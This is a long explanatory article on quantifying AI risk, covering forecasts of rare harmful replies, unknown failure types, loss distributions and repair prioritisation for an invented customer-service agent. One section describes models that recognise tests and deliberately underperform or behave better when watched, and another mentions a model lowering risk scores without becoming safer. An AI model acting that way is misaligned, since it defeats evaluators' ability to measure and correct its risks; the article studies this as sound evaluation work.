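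The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values in many kinds of data tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which forms a straight line on this plot.

On this line, each tenfold increase in requests divides the logarithm of 1/*p* by the same number. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 fails once in 100 million replies, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, so the forecast is two zeros, or one failure in 100 replies, for the riskiest request in 10,000, and one zero, or one in ten, for the riskiest in 100,000. These forecasts are sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest request in 100 failed once in a million replies instead, the last forecast would be about one in 60.

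Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

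| | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | factor of about 50 | factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close. These hit rates are high for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

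Most of these tests also measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much lower than the probability of getting any harmful reply. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per request and checked whether they contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set and above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time.

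All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may have differently shaped tails. The forecasts of the worst request covered at most 90,000 requests, and the forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply covered at most 500,000. Popular services handle billions of requests, and Jones and colleagues could not check the method at that scale.

A later test on other models was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts, marked as toxic, from a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tried. In one example, which they picked for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

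They trace the errors partly to chance and partly to the shape of the tail, which may curve away from the line. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the common kinds of request. Failure C has the same problem, because a test of 100 targets has an 82% chance of including no vulnerable target. In that case, every probability is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate from.

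Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. For a small model, this reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so testers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst request more successfully from their importance-sampling estimates. But their test was easier because they randomly split reworded versions of the same 309 requests between the test set and a larger set only about twice its size.

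### Failure types that nobody has seen

Jones's method can forecast only behaviours that the tester has already named. A risk matrix likewise omits failures that nobody has thought of. Testers can still estimate their chance of meeting a new type of failure with the Good-Turing method, which ecologists use for undiscovered species. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions reveal twelve types of failure, four of which occur only once, the chance that the next session reveals a new type is about 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

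This estimate assumes that the testers fixed the number of sessions in advance. If they keep checking the estimate and stop once it looks good, they will tend to stop on a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that stays valid however often testers check. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than Good-Turing limits, including one that didn't allow for repeated checking.

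The testers have to decide what counts as a new type of failure. Li and colleagues suggest, among other options, counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. The limit also covers only the probability of a new type, not its impact, so an unknown failure with a 0.4% chance of occurring has no obvious place on the impact scale.

### Requests and attackers outside the test

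An upper limit on the failure rate estimated from a test applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If a failure occurs mainly on requests the test rarely includes, a test with no failures doesn't show how rare that failure will be in real use.

Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but about 0.06 against the real queries. That difference is unsurprising for tests that imitate attackers. Kaur points out that the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find.

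Small differences in wording can also change how often a model gives harmful replies. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase each of their requests 25 times without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in seven million for the original wording to one in 700 for the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The lower rate can't be checked by ordinary sampling, but when the researchers sampled directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear sooner.

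Testing a new model on real users' requests reduces the mismatch between test requests and those in real use. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Williams and colleagues to run such tests before release and use them to estimate how often known failures occur. Li and colleagues also extend their own method to cases where the two sets of requests differ. Neither approach can predict requests that people will make only once the new model exists.

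Attackers cause a further difficulty because they choose their requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 always works and the others never do. A test of 520 random requests has a 95% chance of finding nothing, and the resulting upper limit of 0.57% is correct for the average failure rate across requests. But an attacker who finds the working request succeeds every time. For this reason, Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

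Testers can respond by using adaptive attackers of their own. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if each prompt is based on the last reply. One trial can still be strong evidence. If an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single campaign that fails to break a model divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. That is about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a 0.1% rate. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns shift the odds by less than that. Testers therefore need to try their campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur finds that companies almost never report such checks.

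### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it infers that someone is testing it. Kaur cites research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the effect on the results depends on whether it recognises each prompt independently or the whole test at once. Suppose an unsafe model independently recognises 20% of prompts as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Its measured failure rate falls by a fifth, and testers can make up for this by using 25% more prompts. If instead there is a 20% chance that the model recognises the whole test and behaves perfectly throughout, it will pass at least 20% of the time, however many prompts the testers use. A clean run could then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five.

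Kaur makes the general version of this argument. If all of a model's replies depend on one decision about whether it is being tested, extra prompts can't provide more information than that decision allows. Trying the test on a model known to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem if that model, unlike the new one, fails to detect the test. Rare-event estimates and extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness, because both start from the model's behaviour under test.

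Another reason to test with real user requests is that a model is probably less likely to recognise them as a test than obviously harmful requests. The remaining risk that it recognises the test has to be estimated by judgement, because confidence intervals don't account for it.

### What official guidance covers

Official advice on testing AI models now includes statistics, but it mostly concerns what models can do. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, a network of nine countries and the European Union published advice for outside testers.

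*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to check whether they have enough test items to detect the differences they care about, and to make test conditions resemble real use. It does not cover attack testing, measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or interpreting results. A risk team would need all three to estimate the likelihood of a failure from a test in which no attack succeeded.

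Kaur's reporting template gives the most specific advice for that purpose. For each kind of harm, it includes the exact number of failures and trials, what counts as one trial, how many replies the testers sampled per prompt, how strongly the results are correlated, and the upper confidence limit. Companies already have most of this information but seldom publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and trials.

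## From failure rates to a distribution of losses

A failure rate measures how often a system fails, but not how much harm the failures cause. To compare a data leak with a false refund promise, the customer-service company has to know how much each could cost it in a year and how likely each amount is. A loss distribution gives the probability of every possible total loss over a stated period.

### From exposure to a yearly total

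The risk team can build the distribution in four steps:

1. **Exposure:** count the conversations or attacks in the period.
2. **Failures:** use the failure rate to work out the probability of no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.
3. **Loss per failure:** give each failure a cost, or several possible costs with their probabilities.
4. **Total loss:** add up the costs of all the failures in the period and find the probability of each total.

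The cost per failure in the third step has to be an average over all the failures counted in the second. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, separates decisions that a failure affected from decisions in which harm followed. In failure A, the false refund promise, some of the 20,000 customers who hear the promise will never claim the money. The $5 therefore has to be an average over all 20,000, because averaging only over those who claim would overstate the loss.

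*R-BED* also defines incremental loss, which is the loss with the AI minus the loss without it. If human staff would have made $60,000 worth of false promises a year, the agent's incremental loss is $40,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same subtraction to attacks, calculating the loss with and without AI as the number of attacks times their chance of success times the harm per success. The invented example doesn't specify a loss without the AI, so the figures below count the whole loss.

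Let *N* be the number of failures in a year, and let each failure's cost have mean *μ* and variance *σ*². If the costs are independent of each other and of *N*, then:

expected loss = E(*N*) × *μ*

variance of the loss = E(*N*) × *σ*² + Var(*N*) × *μ*²

The first part of the variance exists because some failures cause larger losses than others, and the second because some years have more failures than others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's loss typically is from the average.

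For A, one million independent conversations with a 2% failure rate give an average of 20,000 failures and a variance of 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19,600. Every failure costs $5, so the variance of the loss is 19,600 × 25 = 490,000 and the standard deviation is $700. About 95% of years will cost between $98,600 and $101,400.

The two leaks, B and C, each cost $500,000 on the first success and nothing after that, so *N* is either 0 or 1. B causes a loss in 63.2% of years and C in 0.2%.

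| | Failure A | Failure B | Failure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix score | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected annual loss | $100,000 | $316,000 | $1,000 |
| Standard deviation | $700 | $241,000 | $22,000 |
| Middle year (median) | $100,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Chance of losing more than $50,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.2% |
| Chance of losing more than $200,000 | almost 0% | 63% | 0.2% |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | $101,400 | $500,000 | $20,000 |

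The two rows of chances are points on a loss exceedance curve, which plots the probability of losing more than each amount. A's curve stays near 100% up to about $98,000 and drops almost to zero by $102,000. B's curve is flat at 63% up to $500,000, then falls to zero, and C's has the same shape at 0.2%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends models that produce this kind of output because a regulator can then set a limit on the chance of exceeding a given harm.

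### What the average hides

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. Ranking the three failures by expected harm orders them better than the matrix did, but it leaves out differences that matter to the company.

A is effectively a running cost. The company can budget $100,000 for it every year and will rarely be wrong by more than 2%. B costs either nothing or $500,000 in a given year, never its expected loss of $316,000. If the company had only $400,000 in reserve, it could pay for A, but B would probably make it insolvent within a year. Even C, with an expected loss of $1,000, would have a one-in-500 chance of bankrupting it. A failure that cost exactly $1,000 every year would have the same expected loss as C without the risk of bankruptcy.

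Adding the averages doesn't help because A and B have a combined expected loss of about $416,000 but the actual total will be close to either $100,000 or $600,000.

Financial firms often summarise the bad years with two other figures. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed in no more than 5% of years, and the expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. For C, the value at risk is zero, since 99.8% of years pass without a leak, while the expected shortfall is $20,000. *R-BED* instead defines expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. That works for smooth distributions, but for C it gives $1,000, because every year's loss is at or above zero and so the average includes every year.

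### Heavy tails

So far, we have assumed that every leak causes the same loss. Real losses vary, and in a heavy-tailed distribution a few very large losses account for much of the average.

Suppose a type B leak costs at least $100,000, and the chance that it costs more than *x* dollars is (100,000/*x*)^1.25. The average cost is still $500,000, so B's expected annual loss remains $316,000. But half of all leaks now cost less than $174,000. Only 0.3% cost more than $10 million, and they account for 32% of the average.

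A company that estimated the average loss from its own records would probably get it wrong. With twenty past leaks, there is a 94% chance that none cost more than $10 million, in which case the recorded average would typically be about $343,000. The variance of this distribution is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past losses would never converge, however long the records.

Even A could have a heavier tail than you would expect from its $5 average. If one false promise in 10,000 led to a $20,000 lawsuit and the rest cost $3 each, the average would still be $5 and the expected annual loss would still be $100,000. Its standard deviation, however, would rise from $700 to about $28,000. In about one year in twenty, five or more lawsuits would bring the loss to at least $160,000.

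### When one update causes many failures

A's narrow range also depends on the conversations being independent. But they all use the same model, so a bad update could affect every one of them.

Suppose A's failure rate is 1% in nine years out of ten and 11% in the tenth, after a bad update. The average rate is still 2% and the expected loss is still $100,000, but the actual loss is about $50,000 in most years and $550,000 in the bad one. The standard deviation is about $150,000, more than 200 times the earlier figure, although the correlation between any two conversations is less than 0.05.

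More customers normally make losses more predictable. With independent failures, the standard deviation of A's losses is 7% of the expected loss at 10,000 conversations a year and 0.7% at a million. With the bad update, the ratio stays at about 150% at any volume, because the update affects all conversations at once.

A shared cause can also link different failures. Suppose a company faces ten possible failures, each with a 10% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $500,000. The expected losses add up to $500,000 a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the company has none of these failures in 35% of years and five or more in about one year in 600. If a single update triggers all ten together, the company loses nothing in 90% of years and $5 million in the other 10%.

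Few companies have enough history to estimate how often such an update will happen. *R-BED* accepts tail figures such as value at risk only where there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise it recommends a stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario whose assumptions are listed. The scenario needs no probability, because the purpose is to find out whether the organisation could withstand it. For the customer-service company, the scenario might be an update that exposes several sets of customer records on the same day.

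### Event frequency and loss size

Security teams often organise these estimates with FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for expressing information risks in money. FAIR divides risk into loss event frequency (how often a loss happens) and loss magnitude (how much it costs). Loss event frequency depends on how often attackers try and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

Failure B shows why the team has to define a loss event carefully. Only the first success costs anything, so the loss event is the first success, and the expected loss is $316,000. Counting every success as a $500,000 loss would overstate the expected loss at $500,000, because a thousand attempts with a 0.1% chance of success produce one success a year on average.

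On the cost side, FAIR separates primary losses, which the event causes directly, from secondary losses, which come from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. It lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damage to reputation. Suppose each leak costs $200,000 to investigate and repair and has a 30% chance of bringing a $1 million fine. The average is still $500,000, but the company now has a 44% chance of losing $200,000 in a year and a 19% chance of losing $1.2 million.

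When many inputs are uncertain, working out the exact distribution by hand is impractical, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a number of failures and a cost for each, adds up the costs, and records the total as one simulated year. After many thousands of simulated years, the share with a loss above each amount gives the exceedance curve. Rare losses need long simulations. For example, a run of 1,000 years would contain only about two type C leaks and would have a 14% chance of containing none. A longer run fixes that problem but can't correct a wrong input.

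*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes such a simulation for conventional cyberattacks. It takes the median and 95th percentile of losses in an industry and fits a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The paper acknowledges that this distribution understates the probability of extreme losses. For example, a log-normal distribution with a median of $200,000 and a 95th percentile of $2 million has a mean of about $533,000 and a 0.26% chance of a loss above $10 million. The heavy-tailed distribution for B has similar figures, $500,000 and 0.3%, but it gives a probability about 40 times as high for losses above $100 million. No ordinary company has recorded enough incidents to show which distribution is right.

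### Uncertain rates and uncertain years

A simulation can vary what happens in a particular year, which would be unpredictable even if the team knew every failure rate exactly. It can also vary the rates themselves, which the team knows only roughly.

Suppose the team thinks B's rate per attempt is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 0.3%. The chance of a leak over 1,000 attempts is then 10%, 63% or 95%, which averages to 56%. The expected annual loss is about $280,000, but it would be $48,000 at the lowest rate and $475,000 at the highest. If a report gave only the 56%, readers couldn't see how much a better test could change it.

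Someone who needs a single figure has to decide whether overestimating or underestimating the risk is worse. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) suggests using the upper end of the range for a harm such as users' self-harm, to err on the side of caution. A regulator who wants to minimise unnecessary requirements could use the lower end. Either choice is reasonable if the report states it, but the result is no longer an expected loss.

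### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to carry out these steps for AI. It estimates how much AI adds to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

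The team began by choosing nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in the companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The team favoured combinations that were common in the past, realistic, distinct from one another and likely to become worse with AI.

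Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated a baseline without useful AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the most likely values were:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Some of these inputs are rough. The researchers based their figure of 200 attempts on three estimates: 150, from how much work a ten-person group could do; 350, from past successes; and 400, from the income a group would need. They gave more weight to the first. Their range for the number of groups was 1 to 40.

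Multiplying most likely values also tends to understate the average when the ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. The researchers calculate a mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With the ends of the published ranges as the lowest and highest values, this formula gives means of 13.5 groups, 229 attempts and $0.92 million in damage. Multiplying these means by the same 6.4% chance of success gives expected damage of about $180 million.

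### Estimates from nine experts

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers needed a link between test scores and crime. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if an AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

The experts followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Asking for the range before the confidence level should reduce overconfidence. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert gave up to 50 sets of estimates per round for a single scenario.

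The human experts therefore estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

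A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which others, combines the estimates. If an attack needs several steps, the network multiplies the probability of each step given that the previous ones succeeded. If any one of several independent routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. If attackers' skill affects several steps, the network can include skill as a common cause of those steps.

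Each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one randomly chosen expert, because an expert who gives a high estimate for one factor may do so for the others too. Suppose one expert says 1 for each of three factors and another says 10. Using the same expert for all three factors gives a product of 1 or 1,000, with an average of about 500. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give an average of about 166 and make the extremes look rarer.

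### Results and their ranges

The best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, so AI appeared to help with both the number of attacks and their quality.

The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small companies. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row is probably closer to the present.

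| Annual damage | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whereas the $102 million baseline is a product of separate best guesses, so the fact that they are close doesn't mean that AI added nothing.

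AI seemed to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average by removing part of the upper tail. Some of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the estimation method.

Murray and colleagues vary only the inputs in their simulation, so these percentiles describe uncertainty about the average annual damage. They don't show how damage differs from year to year, as a loss exceedance curve would. If B's rate were known exactly, their method would return $316,000 every time and never show a year with no loss. Leaving out this yearly variation matters less for ransomware, where the baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year. If the attacks were independent, that number would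 typically vary by only about 9%. Shared causes or a few enormous losses would make the omission matter much more, and the researchers say their method probably underestimates heavy tails.

The models also assume that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A success curve averaged over attackers' budgets could provide this factor.

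### Probabilistic risk assessment with bands

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each. It lets regulators set numerical limits. In aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

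*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment that replaces exact probabilities with broad bands. Assessors describe how an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm. They break a scenario into steps, such as a capability existing, someone misusing it and harm following. If the chances of those steps were 50%, 10% and 1%, multiplied together they would give the scenario a probability of 0.05%.

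The assessors then choose one of nine likelihood bands, from about even odds to less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is a risk matrix, but its likelihood bands have numerical limits and the assessors must document their reasons for each choice.

Broad bands are enough to rank risks whose expected losses are far apart. If the team knew only that C's yearly chance was between 0.1% and 1%, C's expected loss would be between $500 and $5,000, well below A's $100,000. But a band from 10% to 100% for B would put B's expected loss between $50,000 and $500,000, so the team couldn't tell whether it was higher or lower than A's.

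When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest well-justified estimate. They also combine scenarios by taking the maximum rather than the average, so that mild ones don't dilute a severe one. This is a sensible way to raise an alarm, but it doesn't measure the total risk. If fifty independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 39%, yet the maximum is the same as for a single scenario. The full output partly makes up for this by including a count of scenarios at each likelihood and severity.

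The two projects also differ in coverage. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately examine many kinds of harm in less depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Murray and colleagues think this could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their nine models are more detailed but can't be added up to give the total risk from cyberattacks.

### Objections to putting numbers on harm

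The most obvious objection is that the data don't exist. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks. Even the available statistics can be hard to use. Murray and colleagues consulted one source that counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each person they think was involved. They estimate 200 a year for a whole group, because they don't count mere scanning for weaknesses as an attack. *CENTRY* likewise has no direct observations of the losses or their probabilities.

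Defenders of the method can reply that a poor estimate may be good enough for some comparisons. C's chance of a leak would have to be 100 times as high for its expected loss to match A's, so the team can rank those two with very little data. B's expected loss exceeds A's only if the attacker makes more than about 223 attempts a year, so the team needs to know more about its attackers to rank A and B. A matrix has the same gaps in its data but doesn't show which ones could change the ranking.

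Another objection is that nine experts may amount to far fewer independent opinions. They read the same reports, see the same baseline and hear each other's arguments. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, nine experts would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Five characters played by one language model are probably even more alike. Making individual estimates before the discussion helps, and so does keeping the disagreements in the final distribution instead of averaging them away. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would accept whatever numbers he was given. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and no procedure can remove an error that all the experts share.

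Some harms have no agreed dollar value. Murray and colleagues measure everything in dollars for simplicity, but acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. Instead of converting such harms into money, the team can draw a separate exceedance curve for each kind, showing, for example, the chance of more than ten injuries in a year. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly define severity separately for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Someone still has to decide how to weigh injuries against dollars, but a matrix requires the same decision. Rating deaths and budget overruns on one scale, as the NPSA template does, implicitly weighs them against each other.

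The last objection is false precision. A figure such as $102 million looks like a measurement even when it comes with a warning that it isn't one, and Wisakanto and colleagues use bands partly to avoid giving that impression. Murray and colleagues answer that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Specific predictions are also easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, the model needs revising, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase could be defended after almost any result.

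Both sides have a point, and the team can largely satisfy both by calculating with its best estimates and ranges and rounding only at the end. For B, it could report "roughly a 60% chance of losing about half a million dollars", which claims little precision but still clearly distinguishes B from C.

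## Deciding what to fix first under uncertainty

A real risk team would know failure B's success rate only from a test. Suppose testers made 100 attempts on each of 20 targets and got two leaks, on different targets. Two leaks in 2,000 attempts suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. Over an attacker's 1,000 attempts, the ends of that interval give an 11% and a 97% chance of a leak, so B's expected annual loss could be from about $57,000 to $487,000. Failure A, the false refund promise, costs about $100,000 a year, which is inside that range.

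### Overlapping ranges are not ties

Calling A and B equal would be a mistake. B has a lower expected impact than A only if its leak rate is below about 0.022% per attempt. At that rate, a test of 2,000 attempts would produce two or more leaks only about 7% of the time.

To calculate the probability that B is the larger risk, the team has to state which failure rates it thought plausible before the test. If it thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior), the probability is about 99%. The interval includes $100,000 because that figure is hard to rule out completely, but most of the probability lies well above it.

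A uniform prior is hard to defend, since it gives a 50% chance that most attempts succeed. The team might instead give every tenfold range of rates the same probability, so that a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. The probability that B exceeds A is then about 93%, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of prior.

The ranges for two losses can overlap even when one loss is probably larger. Suppose two failures have estimated losses of $100,000 and $130,000, each with a standard error of $10,000. Their 95% intervals are roughly $80,000 to $120,000 and $110,000 to $150,000. If the errors are independent, the second loss still has a 98% chance of being larger, because the first estimate is unlikely to be far too low while the second is far too high.

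The same error often affects several estimates, however. Two leaks that depend on the same attacker will both cause larger losses if the attacker is more persistent than expected, which may leave their order unchanged. With a longer list of failures, the team can simulate the whole ranking. Each run draws one value for every uncertain input, applies that value to every failure the input affects, and ranks the failures by the resulting losses. The share of runs in which a failure comes first is the probability that it is the largest risk.

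### The largest risk and the best repair

The company can't decide where to spend its money just by knowing that B is the largest risk, as Cox pointed out about risk matrices. The decision depends on what each repair costs and how much loss it prevents.

| | Cost of repair | Annual loss before | Annual loss after | Saving in first year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 90% of A's loss | $20,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $70,000 |
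| Halve B's rate per attempt | $100,000 | $316,000 | $197,000 | $119,000 | $19,000 |

The repair for A saves $4.50 for every dollar spent, and the repair for B saves $1.19. The company should therefore fix A first, although B's risk is about three times as large. With $120,000, it should fix both.

Savings per dollar are a less reliable guide when a repair can't be done in part. If the company had exactly $100,000 and would lose whatever it didn't spend, B's repair would prevent more loss. How long the repairs last also matters. If both lasted three years under the same conditions, savings minus costs would be $250,000 for A and $258,000 for B. A model update could undo either repair much sooner.

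Halving B's rate cuts its loss by less than half because a persistent attacker has many chances. The annual chance of a leak falls only from 63% to 39%. The same repair would save about $3,300 against an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts, since a leak would still be almost certain, and about $2,500 against one who makes ten, since a leak was already unlikely. The saving peaks at $125,000 for about 1,400 attempts, and it exceeds the repair's cost only between about 650 and 2,570 attempts.

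Limiting the number of attempts can work much better. The account bans considered earlier would cut B's annual chance to 9.1% if attackers couldn't open new accounts. That would save about $271,000 without making the model any harder to break.

### When another test is worth its cost

More testing is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the company does. Its value can't exceed the value of perfect information, which is how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the company knew the answer before deciding.

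The $100,000 repair that halves B's rate saves about $108,000 when averaged over the rates that the first test left plausible under the uniform prior, so the company should go ahead. If the team knew the rate exactly, it would skip the repair for rates below 0.065% or above 0.26%. The rate has about a 25% chance of being in one of those ranges, but in the most likely of those cases the company would lose little by repairing unnecessarily. Knowing the rate exactly would be worth only about $5,000, so a $20,000 test would be a waste for this decision.

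A much smaller test can be worth far more. Suppose the testers had instead made one attempt on each of 2,000 targets and got two leaks. That result fits B, where every target leaks on 0.1% of attempts, as well as it fits C, where 0.2% of targets leak half the time. Suppose also that the team considers B and C equally likely and could prevent all leaks for $100,000 by removing the agent's access to the records. Without further testing, it should pay, because the average expected loss is about $159,000. But if the failure is C, the expected loss is only $1,000, so paying wastes $99,000. Since there is a 50% chance of that, finding out which failure it has is worth half of $99,000, or $49,500.

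Twenty more attempts, ten on each of the two leaking targets, would almost settle whether the failure is B or C. Another leak is practically certain if the failure is C, but there is only a 2% chance of one if it is B.

Testing also delays the repair. If an attacker's 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over the year, each week before B is fixed carries a 1.9% chance of a leak, or an expected loss of about $9,500. If the repair would stop the leaks completely, another week of testing is justified only if it is worth more than that.

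### When a tail limit should override the average

Expected loss is a reasonable basis for ranking when the company can absorb a bad year, but a poor one when a single loss would bankrupt the company or when irreversible harm would fall on people who never agreed to it. In those cases, the company can first set a limit on the chance of a severe loss, then compare the costs of the repairs that meet it.

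Suppose the company can't survive a loss of more than $400,000 and accepts at most a 1% chance of one each year. A and C meet this limit, C with a 0.2% chance, but B's chance is 63%. Fixing A is still the best value for money, but it doesn't bring B within the limit, and neither halving B's rate nor the account bans would be enough.

The company would have to cut B's rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001% per attempt, and would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a failure to show that it had succeeded. Restricting the attacker to ten attempts a year would also meet the limit. Removing the agent's access to the records would be easier to verify than either of these. The limit should apply to the combined chance of all severe failures, since several small chances add up.

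### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Teams that secure ordinary software also face far more flaws than they can fix. Many rank flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The main alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers trying to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes both.

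Severity and likelihood of exploitation can rank flaws very differently. In an example from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.08% chance of exploitation, and another has a severity of 7.4 and a 1% chance. Severity alone would put the first flaw ahead, although attackers are about twelve times as likely to try the second.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* compares the two approaches on 139,473 flaws, using scores from 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, sensors recorded exploitation attempts against 3,852 of them.

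| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws that it catches | Share of chosen flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

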